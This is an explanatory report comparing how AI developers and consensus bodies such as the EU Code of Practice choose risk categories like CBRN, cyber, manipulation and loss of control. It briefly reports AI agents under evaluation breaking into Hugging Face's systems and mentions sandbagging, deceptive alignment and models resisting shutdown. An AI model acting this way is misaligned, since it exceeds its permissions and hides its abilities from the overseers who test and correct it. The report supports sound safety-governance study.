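# Consensus-based and developer-led ways of identifying AI risks compared

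## What a list of AI risks does, and two ways of drawing one up

An AI risk taxonomy is an ordered list of the kinds of harm that an organisation or a rule treats as risks of AI. Companies that train AI models write such lists, and so do standards bodies, legislators, panels of scientists and academic researchers. The lists partly overlap. Most lists for the most advanced models include help with making biological weapons, while only some lists include job losses, biased output or false information.

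The differences matter because listing a risk can affect how an AI model is developed and when it is released. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, has three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. For each category, OpenAI's staff write a threat model, which sets out who could cause the harm, how they could do it, and what the AI model would contribute. They then set capability thresholds and test models against them. A model that reaches the High threshold cannot be released until safeguards are ready. At the Critical threshold, safeguards must be ready while the model is still in development, and OpenAI's policy is to halt development if it has not yet worked out what they would be. In September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI placed a model at the Critical level for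 the first time, because of Astra's cybersecurity capabilities. The framework would have had no threshold for those capabilities without a cybersecurity category.

A list of risks also affects how a developer assigns staff. In the first version of its framework, OpenAI gave a dedicated Preparedness team the job of research, evaluation and monitoring. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the team in July 2026, but OpenAI says it still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI was rewriting version 2 of the framework by August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

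A developer can also remove a risk from its list. In April 2025 OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework and left it to its rules for model behaviour, its limits on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse. The framework therefore no longer has a threshold for persuasion that could hold up a release. Fortune (2025) reported that some critics singled out the removal, while others welcomed the new version's clearer categories.

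In law, listing a risk can create duties. The EU's AI Act sets stricter rules for riskier applications and few or no rules for spam filters or computer games, according to *Risk levels*, a guide to the Act by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The Act has a separate concept, systemic risk, for the most capable general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines this as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" that significantly affects the EU market, because of the models' reach or effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and that can spread at scale along the value chain.

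Developers can show that they meet the Act's duties on such risks by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025. Its safety chapter, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, requires a signatory that identifies a systemic risk to write scenarios for it, run model evaluations, estimate its probability and severity, and keep monitoring it after release. If the risk is unacceptable, the signatory may not proceed until it has added safeguards and reassessed the model. Every signatory must assess four risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (CBRN); harmful manipulation; and loss of control, meaning that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. For these four, it must define measurable tiers of capability. It has to assess other risks only if its own search identifies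 them, and it may measure them another way if tiers do not suit.

### Hazard, risk and marginal risk

A hazard is a source of potential harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), a survey that follows the vocabulary of international standards, gives high voltage and disease-causing agents as examples. The AI Act and the safety standards both define risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. If an icy front step is the hazard, the risk is the chance that someone slips on it combined with how bad the injury would be, so the risk is larger for a frail visitor than for a postman in boots.

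Risk identification is the step at which people decide which risks to analyse. A household that lists "falls, fire, burst pipes" before winter has identified risks, and its list is a small risk taxonomy. Analysis, evaluation and mitigation come afterwards, so a risk left off the list usually receives none of them. Taxonomies help reduce blind spots, but Ziosi and colleagues relay a warning that they can also give a misleading sense of completeness where data are lacking. They also find that companies' own frameworks deal mostly with what a model can do, and less with the tools it can access or the setting in which people use it.

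Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already allow. It is difficult to choose what to compare the model with. Developers have used human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model and their competitors' models. Ziosi and colleagues describe how a moving baseline can make each release look hardly worse than the last while the total risk climbs. OpenAI applies a version of marginal risk when it chooses which harms to track. A tracked harm must be "net new", meaning that nobody could have brought it about in the same way with the tools available in, for example, 2021. Because the date is fixed, a category stays on the list even after every competitor sells the same capability, whereas a comparison with competitors' models could remove it.

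Severity needs a cut-off as well, and the cut-off can vary even within one company. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The company's May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet European and Californian law, defines severe harm to include a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses.

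### Two families of lists

In a developer-led list, the companies that build the models choose the categories, define them and measure them. In a consensus-based list, several kinds of parties, or a body of scientists, decide the categories under a stated procedure. Developers can test models that nobody outside the company has seen, and they can revise a list as soon as they learn something new, but they are also deciding how their own products will be judged. Critics of categories chosen this way include Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models.

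"Consensus" can mean at least four different things. One is formal standards consensus, which delegates to bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) reach by drafting, commenting and voting under fixed rules. The process is slow. Ziosi and colleagues note that the main standards for managing AI risk, two of them published in 2023, come largely from work that began before general-purpose models arrived.

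Scientific assessment works by reviewing the evidence. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second *International AI Safety Report* with guidance from more than 100 experts, including a panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The writers had full discretion over the content, and according to a disclaimer, the report does not necessarily represent the views of its chair, any individual contributor or the governments behind it. Agreement here means that a group of specialists found the report a fair account of the research, without voting on it line by line.

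In multi-stakeholder drafting, industry, civil society, academia and public authorities all comment on a text that someone else writes. For the European Code's safety chapter, the writers were independent experts whom the European Commission had appointed as chairs and vice-chairs. They worked for nine months, through several rounds of drafts, and mention "difficult trade-offs" in a statement at the top of the Future of Life Institute page. A text written this way can be final even if some of the people who commented on it still object.

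The last kind is pooling, in which researchers collect published lists and merge them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which 272 experts rated risks using categories from a synthesis of 43 earlier classifications. The study used the Delphi method, a structured way of collecting expert judgements over several rounds. It counted a rating as consensus if, on a five-point scale, at least 90% of the ratings fell within one point of the group's median and more than half equalled the median. With twenty experts and a median of 4, at least eighteen ratings would have to be 3, 4 or 5, and at least eleven of those would have to be 4. This is a strict test of whether experts rate a risk alike, but it does not test whether the risk belongs on the list, because the categories were already set.

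The two families draw on each other a good deal. The reviewers of the *International AI Safety Report* include eighteen companies, among them Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and developers commented on the European Code throughout. Pooled lists also use developers' work. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) describes a taxonomy by DeepMind researchers as one of the most widely used. OpenAI, in turn, takes advice on its categories from academics, the US government and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and credits Meta's framework with partly inspiring its entry criteria.

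It is more useful to sort the cases by who can remove a category. At OpenAI, an internal group of senior staff makes recommendations, the leadership approves or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the result. OpenAI removed persuasion from its list through this process. A signatory to the European Code cannot remove any of the four compulsory risks, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* now includes harmful manipulation, which is closely related to persuasion, as one of its four categories. OpenAI calls its approach to this category "exploratory" and believes that monitoring after release may suit such risks better than tests beforehand. An outside body can put a risk on a company's list, but this does not give the company good tests for it.

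### Four questions to put to any list

*Inclusiveness* concerns who takes part and who has the resources to do so. An open invitation to comment is more useful to a company with a policy department than to a charity with one part-time researcher. ISO's guidance on AI risk lists many groups to consider, from suppliers and end users to affected communities and society at large. In practice, according to Ziosi and colleagues, methods for systematically involving affected people remain limited or little used.

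*Transparency* depends on whether the list-makers publish their reasons, evidence and changes. A good model is the risk register used in safety engineering, a running record of the risks found, the assumptions and methods behind them, and each revision. Transparency also depends on who can read the record. Signatories of the European Code must explain every update of their framework in a changelog and give the EU's AI Office the unredacted text. The public may see much less. OpenAI, for example, describes its *Frontier Governance Framework* as the publicly available summary of the document it keeps to meet these requirements.

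*Falsifiability* is about what would count against including a category. Some claims are about present models, such as "This model gives novices real help in making a known biological weapon." Researchers can test that claim by giving the model to one group of novices, withholding it from another and comparing how far each group gets. Other claims are conditional forecasts, such as the claim that people may lose the ability to stop AI agents if the agents keep becoming more capable and harder to monitor. No experiment on today's models can refute that forecast, although experiments can provide evidence about its separate steps.

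In the summer of 2026, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's systems. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a brief by the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, separates what the incident shows from where the same mechanisms might lead. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also does not take the uncertainty as evidence that the systems will stay controllable.

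The two sorts of claim are easy to confuse because a test result usually concerns a model, while a list consists of categories. If a model fails every test of skill with pathogens, that counts against the claim that this model is dangerous, but hardly against keeping the category, since next year's model may pass. Evidence against the category would have to show that the harm depends on something no model can supply. OpenAI comes close to arguing this about nuclear weapons when it points out that they require fissile material and specialised equipment, though it keeps them in its CBRN category.

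A list of AI risks should still be open to risks that no one can yet measure. Ziosi and colleagues observe that capability thresholds suit some risks badly, including those to fundamental rights, because a model's performance on a test does not reveal them. Policymakers also face what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. If they act early, they may entrench measures that do not work, but if they wait, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. The European Code leans towards acting early, and its signatories accept that trends in research and adoption should inform which risks they identify. A list can therefore include a forecast, but its proponents should label it as a forecast and state which observations would make them withdraw it.

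*Process integrity* is about whether people with a stake in the outcome could bend the procedure. It has four parts:

- balance, so that no single interest dominates the drafting;
- disclosure, so that participants declare who employs or funds them;
- equal access to the drafts and to the people who write them;
- appeal, so that someone who loses an argument can ask another body to look at it again.

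An inclusive process can still give a few organisations undue influence, for instance if hundreds send in comments but only a handful meet the drafters in private. Companies have a motive to seek such influence when their duties depend on risk categories, since a small change in a definition can spare them a great deal of work.

### Chronology

OpenAI introduced its framework in late 2023, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. The first international AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, led to the *International AI Safety Report*. Developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* came out in January 2025, and Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks that year.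 The European Commission released the Code of Practice on 10 July 2025, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 26 August 2025. The second *International AI Safety Report* came out in February 2026. The UN panel released its first report, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

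## How developers choose the risk categories in their safety frameworks

Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by late 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Most of the companies track two to four kinds of harm, chosen from CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, AI systems that escape control, and manipulation. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, describes how companies arrive at such a short list. It surveys the practice of the Forum's six members at the time: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

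### From threat model to category

Threat modelling starts with preliminary research and conversations with experts. Some analysts begin with a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack that sets off a financial crisis, and ask how an AI model might help cause it. Others begin with something a model can do and ask who might misuse it, or how it might cause harm by accident. The Forum thinks good threat modelling combines the two approaches. Analysts who start from catastrophes find only those that somebody has already imagined, while those who start from capabilities can miss harms that come from how people use a fairly ordinary model.

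Once a field looks worth pursuing, analysts commission forecasts, survey specialists, hold workshops, act out scenarios in tabletop exercises and study what happened with similar technologies. They do this to narrow a broad worry into something that can be tested. For example, "AI and chemical weapons" is too vague, so they might narrow it to "AI helps a person of low or moderate skill to make a known chemical weapon". This version specifies an actor and a task, so analysts can work out which abilities the model would need and which other tools the person would use.

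Few companies publish their analysis of how a model could cause harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a scenario from Meta in which a model carries out an entire break-in to a fully patched corporate network, without human help and for much less than criminals charge for the same service. Meta pairs the scenario with the ability to solve complex security puzzles as reliably as a professional, which would make the attack possible. xAI breaks the design of a biological or chemical weapon into five steps.

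Developers rely heavily on experts because they have few accidents to learn from. A nuclear engineer can use decades of failure records to estimate how often a valve fails. The Forum writes that estimates of extreme AI risk are mostly qualitative, and that any numbers often come from expert opinion. The companies choose whom to consult, and the Forum describes no common rule for selecting the experts or publishing their advice. This can entrench the existing risk categories, because a company that already tracks biology and cybersecurity will invite specialists in those fields, who know most about the harms already on its list. Some developers partly offset this by also consulting people from other fields and studying how customers use their released models.

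The Forum then gives four features that make a risk suitable for a safety framework:

- *Heightened marginal risk*: the model does more than replace an existing tool, such as a search engine, that works about as well.
- *Severity and scale*: the harm to public safety and security could be catastrophic, meaning severe harm to many people or economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars.
- *Credibility*: there is a believable route from the model to the harm, even if the harm is unlikely.
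- *Velocity and irreversibility*: the harm could happen at once or be impossible to undo, so that developers may have no time to react.

The Forum presents these as features that the risks share, so a risk needs all four. Under OpenAI's own five-part test, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. Measurability, which is not among the Forum's four features, excludes categories for which nobody could set a threshold. It can also exclude a harm because researchers have not yet found a way to measure it.

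### Three harms put through the criteria

Help with biological weapons easily meets the criteria for a risk category. A model that could coach a novice through work that used to require a trained virologist would offer much more than a search engine does, although only experiments can show whether a particular model does so. Britain's National Risk Register calls an event catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people, and a contagious pathogen could kill far more. Analysts can describe step by step how a model's help could lead to such an attack, and nobody can recall a virus after its release.

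Large-scale discrimination meets the criteria less well. If thousands of employers screened job applications with the same model, and it marked down applicants from one ethnic group, the route to harm would be credible because it requires no further advance in AI. The marginal risk is arguable, since older screening software can discriminate too, but a single model used everywhere could keep the same person from getting any job in a city. If two million applicants each lost $10,000 in wages, the damage would total $20 billion, roughly the minimum for the Forum's severity criterion.

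The velocity and irreversibility criterion excludes discrimination. The harm from a biased hiring model builds up over months of routine decisions and leaves a pattern in the hiring figures, and employers can stop using the model and compensate the applicants. Some losses are permanent, such as a career that never started, but there is time to notice and intervene. A developer could also exclude discrimination on severity, by deciding that lost wages are not a matter of "public safety and security".

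Unlike discrimination, AI-made sexual abuse imagery meets the criterion of rapid, irreversible harm, because a picture can spread within minutes and the victim can never get it back. Marginal risk is also high, because an image generator lets someone without any skill make realistic pictures of a real child. The threat is credible because people already do this. The category is excluded because it does not meet the threshold for severity and scale. Each picture can gravely harm one person, but no single incident kills thousands of people or costs tens of billions of dollars.

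That result depends on counting incidents one at a time. If a developer added up everyone harmed through one image generator over a year, the total might well amount to "severe harm to many people". The Forum acknowledges that developers have no standard numerical definition of severity, so each company can choose how to count.

The two harms that fail the criteria have the most direct evidence of occurring. The criteria select for catastrophe, so a smaller or slower harm that fails any one of them is excluded, however strong the evidence for it. Developers answer that safety frameworks are an extra layer for extreme risks and that other policies deal with the rest. Anthropic points to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts, and Google to its AI Principles. This division is reasonable, but harms left to those policies are not subject to the framework's thresholds, which can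 delay a release.

The Forum also argues that extreme risks suit these frameworks because countries generally agree about them, whereas culture may shape how people see other AI risks. This argument justifies leaving out discrimination better than it justifies leaving out child sexual abuse imagery, which is a crime in most countries.

### Whose consensus?

According to the Forum, "consensus is emerging" that three domains belong in safety frameworks: CBRN threats, advanced cyber threats and advanced autonomous behaviour. It bases this on every member's framework including risks from at least two of the three, so a company could leave out any one of them and still count towards the consensus.

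This differs from the consensus of a standards body or a scientific panel because all the parties are companies that build the models, and the Forum describes no vote or formal right of objection, although it invites comments on the published report. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) cites the Forum's reports and the policies of Anthropic and OpenAI as part of the discussion that informed it, and OpenAI takes advice on its categories from the Forum. Because the companies read one another's work, the similarity of their six lists is weaker evidence than it would be if they had drawn them up independently. However, the European Code, on which developers only commented, includes close counterparts of all three domains among its compulsory risks.

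The Forum writes that deciding how much risk is acceptable "requires inclusive public discourse, diverse stakeholder input" and suitable governance. But companies already make part of that decision when they set the severity criterion. A company that sets the threshold at tens of billions of dollars has decided that its framework will not cover a harm of one billion.

### The lists in force in late 2026

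Three of the most influential frameworks now differ more than claims of consensus suggest. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 8 July 2026. Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its framework on 17 April 2026. OpenAI's version 2 dates from April 2025, and the company was still applying it in September 2026 while working on a successor.

| Kind of harm | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 |
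|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Two thresholds: known weapons and novel weapons | Tracked Category | Part of the CBRN category |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | No threshold | No Tracked Category | Part of the CBRN category |
| Cyberattacks | No threshold | Tracked Category | Own category |
| Automated AI research | Threshold for automated research in key fields, tested on AI research for now | Tracked Category | Two levels: acceleration and full automation |
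| Misaligned AI or loss of control | Threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Research categories only | Early-warning level for stealth and awareness of its situation |
| Harmful manipulation | No threshold | Removed in April 2025 | Own category, marked exploratory |

In *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's research categories are areas that the company studies but does not yet track with thresholds. They include undermining safeguards and sandbagging, which is when a model hides its abilities during a test.

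Developers can also use the same label for very different thresholds. For automated AI research, one of OpenAI's thresholds is a full generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic sets its threshold at double the usual rate of progress, if automation is plausibly a substantial cause, or at models that could replace its entire research staff at competitive cost. Google DeepMind's acceleration level requires progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" but gives no number. If automation tripled the rate of AI progress, that would probably cross Anthropic's threshold and fall short of this OpenAI threshold. Whether it reached Google DeepMind's level would depend on how the company interpreted "substantially".

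The table leaves out the documents that companies write for regulators. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, neither of which is a Tracked Category. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach, however. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework. These companies therefore have one list of risks that they chose and another that reflects what the law requires. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a GovAI researcher considers the split unnecessary and tentatively welcomes Google's decision to keep a single document.

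### How categories came and went

OpenAI dropped persuasion in April 2025, with its leadership's approval, saying that it wanted "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". Stelling and colleagues found that OpenAI published its five criteria but did not explain why the excluded categories failed them. Outsiders can only guess, but persuasion may have failed on measurability, or on speed, because campaigns that change people's beliefs tend to take time and opponents can answer them.

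In version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, published on 22 September 2025, Google DeepMind added a category for models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour "systematically and substantially" in high-stakes situations, causing harm at severe scale. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, wrote that the category built on the company's research into how generative AI manipulates people. A company representative told Axios that the company also had new evaluations, some with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). So Google added the category partly because it had started to find ways of measuring manipulation.

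Google DeepMind also concedes that harms from manipulation develop more slowly and that society can defend itself against them. It keeps the category but cites these points as a reason to avoid costlier security measures for such models. Under the Forum's velocity criterion, the slower development would count against including manipulation at all. Two companies can therefore accept similar facts about a harm and still disagree about whether to include it as a risk category.

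Developers respond differently to weak evidence. Cohere, a Canadian developer, leaves out radiological and nuclear risks, autonomy, and self-replication because it considers the methods used to study them too immature. Google calls severe-risk research on manipulation "nascent" but includes manipulation as an exploratory category. Including it gives researchers a reason to develop tests, though the threshold may mean little for some years. Cohere avoids setting such a threshold, but if companies track only well-studied risks, they have less reason to fund research on the others.

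Google's list has also changed in other ways. Version 1.0, dated 17 May 2024, covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, according to *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* in AGORA, a database of AI policies. Version 2.0, dated 4 February 2025, added deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*. Both dates come from Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework*, a page listing every version.

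Version 3.1 of Google's framework combined misalignment and machine-learning research in one domain. Google did not mention the merger in the note about this version that it added to its September announcement, and the GovAI reviewer could only presume that the two risks involve similar threats and call for similar safeguards. It is also unclear who decided to merge them. Google writes that "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review updates, but the GovAI review points out that the company does not name who is responsible for which decisions or who can block a release.

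Anthropic leaves a better record of how it chooses its risk categories. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that Anthropic also briefs on its risk assessments. Anthropic publishes a summary of each change and, for most updates, a marked-up comparison with the previous version. In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state to develop CBRN weapons, and it split its threshold for AI research into two. In May 2026 it rewrote the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to match the threat more closely.

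Misalignment has become more prominent in Anthropic's policy. Under the earlier version, Anthropic had to write a case about misalignment risks once a model crossed a threshold for automating AI research. By February 2026, it was finding it hard to rule out that a model had crossed this threshold, and it described its assessments as "more subjective than we would like". This difficulty had already led it to promise reports on the risk of sabotage for its more capable models, whether or not they crossed the threshold. The current policy has a separate threshold for misaligned AI, which applies when people rely heavily on an AI system that has access to sensitive assets.

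### Twelve frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored twelve frameworks to find out how much companies commit to. They covered the Forum's six members and Cohere, G42, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA and xAI. All twelve companies had promised a framework at the Seoul summit in 2024. Six others that made the same promise, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not published one.

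The study has 65 weighted criteria. They come from an earlier paper by Campos and colleagues, who adapted risk management in aviation, nuclear power, banking and other high-risk industries to advanced AI. The criteria fall into four groups that count equally:

- identifying risks;
- analysing and evaluating them;
- treating them with safeguards;
- governing the whole process.

Each framework received 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion. A score of 0 means the company did not mention the subject, and 50% means it had a structured approach with important gaps. Firm commitments ("we will") scored higher than tentative ones ("we may consider"). One researcher first scored three of the groups and another scored governance, then two more checked all 780 scores for consistency. The researchers published the quotation and reasoning behind each score, so companies can dispute particular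 judgements.

The median overall score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 51%, the score a company would get by copying the best existing commitment on every criterion. Most companies could therefore improve a great deal by adopting commitments their competitors have already put in writing, which weakens the claim that better commitments are impractical.

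| Group of criteria | Median | Highest company score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 28% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |

Every company scored between 0 and 10% on finding unknown risks. The researchers looked for a commitment to open-ended testing, in which testers probe a model without a fixed list of dangers, or another way to discover new kinds of harm. Amazon and G42 suggested that testing might reveal something new, and NVIDIA suggested that it might test for "emerging risks", but no company described a process for doing so. This is a serious weakness in a list of risks for a technology whose abilities keep changing. Version 3.1 of Google's framework now commits the company to keep assessing whether other domains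 could produce severe risks, but it gives no method or timetable.

Companies also rarely explained why they had left risks out, and only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% for doing so. Meta and xAI scored highest for describing how a harm would come about, with 41% and 31%. None of the twelve companies published probability or severity scores for its threat scenarios.

Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the most risk it is willing to accept. A complete statement would combine a harm with a probability, for instance "at most a one in 10,000 chance per year that our model contributes to more than 1,000 deaths". No company had published such a statement. Meta scored highest, with 22%, for describing the outcomes it wants to prevent, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. OpenAI defines how bad a severe harm is but not what probability of one it would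 accept. Without a probability, an outsider cannot tell whether a threshold is cautious or lax, and a company can relax its standards without contradicting anything it has written.

Oversight was also weak. The median score for having a senior executive dedicated to risk was 0%, and seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on involving internal auditors. The people who choose the categories therefore face little formal challenge inside their companies, at least on paper.

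The study scored only the frameworks, so a company with careful staff and a short document could score lower than one that makes elaborate promises and breaks them. The scores mostly measure whether a commitment exists, not how good it is, so a company could earn credit for a threshold set far too high. Scoring also involved judgement, and other rankings differ. This study puts Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch gives Google 20% and Meta 5%, partly because it also considers what companies do outside their frameworks.

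The researchers had some stake in the result too. Siméon Campos, whose paper supplied the criteria, co-wrote the study. The researchers also disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which ranked third. The benchmark is deliberately ambitious, so 18% does not mean that a typical company does 18% of what is feasible.

The peer ceiling for risk analysis looks too low. It equals OpenAI's score of 28%, but Meta and Google DeepMind beat OpenAI on some criteria in that group, so it should be higher. The text of the study gives 30% in one place. This discrepancy hardly affects the main findings. A bigger problem for anyone using the scores today is that they apply to version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since replaced with a very different one.

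Company frameworks can also be criticized by comparison with general risk-management standards. Ziosi and colleagues found that the frameworks focus on capability, which is only one of the factors that affect a harm's probability. A modestly capable model with access to a hospital's records may be riskier than a highly capable one with no access.

The gap between developers' frameworks and established safety standards is partly narrowing. Version 3.1 of Google's framework sets out a sequence familiar to safety engineers: identify risks, assess them before safeguards, apply the safeguards, assess the remaining risk and decide whether to accept it. However, standards based on work that predates general-purpose AI cannot simply replace developers' frameworks.

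### The case for letting developers choose

Developers can examine a model before anyone else. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity. It immediately extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). An outside committee without access to Astra could not have known about this possible risk. Developers have an even greater advantage in assessing automated AI research, where Google can use records of how much its models speed up its own work.

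But a company can share its access with outsiders. Anthropic has committed to an outside review if a risk report covers a model that crosses its AI research threshold and the public version omits important information. The reviewers would see almost everything, could publish their disagreements, and would not be allowed to have a financial interest in Anthropic. Google says only that it may involve outside parties where appropriate. Access to a model is also more useful for identifying some harms than others. Testers can use it to check whether the model can find security flaws, but the evidence of discriminatory hiring is in employers' records.

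Developers also have the advantage of speed. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. When readers noticed that its new definition of doubled progress was ambiguous, Anthropic corrected the wording within six weeks. No international standard changes that fast. This is a small example of outsiders improving a developer's text, but it depended on Anthropic choosing to act on their comments.

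A company can weaken its list just as quickly. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version of August 2025 did not. In July, xAI had released Grok 4, which Stelling and colleagues note exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber evaluations. This does not prove that xAI removed the thresholds because of Grok 4, but a rule-maker with no model to sell would not have faced that suspicion. A changelog that gives reasons makes such changes easier to judge, and a fixed delay before any weakening takes effect would help further.

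Developers' technical knowledge is a strong argument for letting them choose the risk categories in cybersecurity and AI research, where their own staff are experts. A general committee would struggle to write Meta's network scenario or to define a doubling of AI progress. The argument is weaker in biology, where companies already depend on outside specialists. Knowing how a model works also gives developers no special authority to decide which harms matter enough to delay a product. The Forum accepts this when it calls for public discussion of acceptable risk.

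Technical judgement can also link safeguards to risk categories in odd ways. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of version 2, notes that cyber was the only category that triggered safeguards against misalignment, so a misaligned model with weak hacking skills would not have triggered them. In August 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI disclosed that its earlier monitoring had not covered every run, in training or elsewhere, in which models used tools. It said that it needed a broader approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

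Finally, developers have sometimes acted on their own lists even when this delayed training and required substantial computing power. Because of the Hugging Face break-in and the evidence about Astra, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It did so without needing a regulator to discover the problem first. In mid-August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and the new monitoring was using about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitored. This is good evidence that a category on a company's own list can affect what the company does, although the break-in had also given OpenAI an urgent reason to act.

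It is harder to know whether a company would do the same when a competitor was about to overtake it. The first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic (2026) rewrote the policy in February 2026, after more than two years' experience with it. The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it will not commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, expected the change to upset some people. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post giving his own views, he pointed out that the company had always been able to revise its policy and had warned that it might do so if competitors did not follow similar rules.

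Anthropic argues that a careful developer that stops alone may let careless ones set the pace and lose its chance to do safety research. That is a serious argument, but every developer can make it about the others. If they all do, each company's list of risks constrains it only as much as it expects its competitors to be constrained. Anthropic draws a similar conclusion, writing that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough.

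## How the risk list in the European Code of Practice changed

The European Code of Practice is an attempt to have people outside the companies decide which risks a developer must address. The EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, chose thirteen independent experts to write it. Between November 2024 and July 2025 they published three drafts and a final text, and the number of mandatory risks fell from six to four. The experts removed discrimination from the mandatory list and made automated AI research part of another category. They never added AI-made sexual abuse imagery to the list.

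### What the AI Act means by systemic risk

The experts had to use the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) of the AI Act, under which a risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, significantly affect the EU market and be able to spread at scale. Article 3(64) describes high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Neither article names a particular danger. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reprints both above its own list of risks.

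Recital 110 of the AI Act names specific dangers. A recital is an introductory passage in an EU law that helps people interpret the articles but creates no duties. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) cites several of the recital's examples: easier development of chemical or biological weapons, problems in controlling autonomous models, and "harmful discrimination or disinformation at scale". The recital also names offensive cyber capabilities, major accidents, disruption of critical sectors and harm to privacy. It does not rank these dangers, and people could cite it to argue for including either weapons or discrimination on the Code's list.

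### From six mandatory risks to four

The first draft of the Code came out on 14 November 2024, according to *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, an overview by the Washington think tank CSIS. In the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), experts listed six risks that every signatory would treat as systemic. The first four were cyber offence, CBRN weapons, loss of control and the automated use of models for AI research. The fifth, persuasion and manipulation, was very broad, covering disinformation, election interference and even the "oversimplification of knowledge". The sixth was large-scale illegal discrimination.

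The experts left open how to treat child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. They published the list before publishing criteria for deciding whether a risk is systemic, and asked commenters what those criteria should be.

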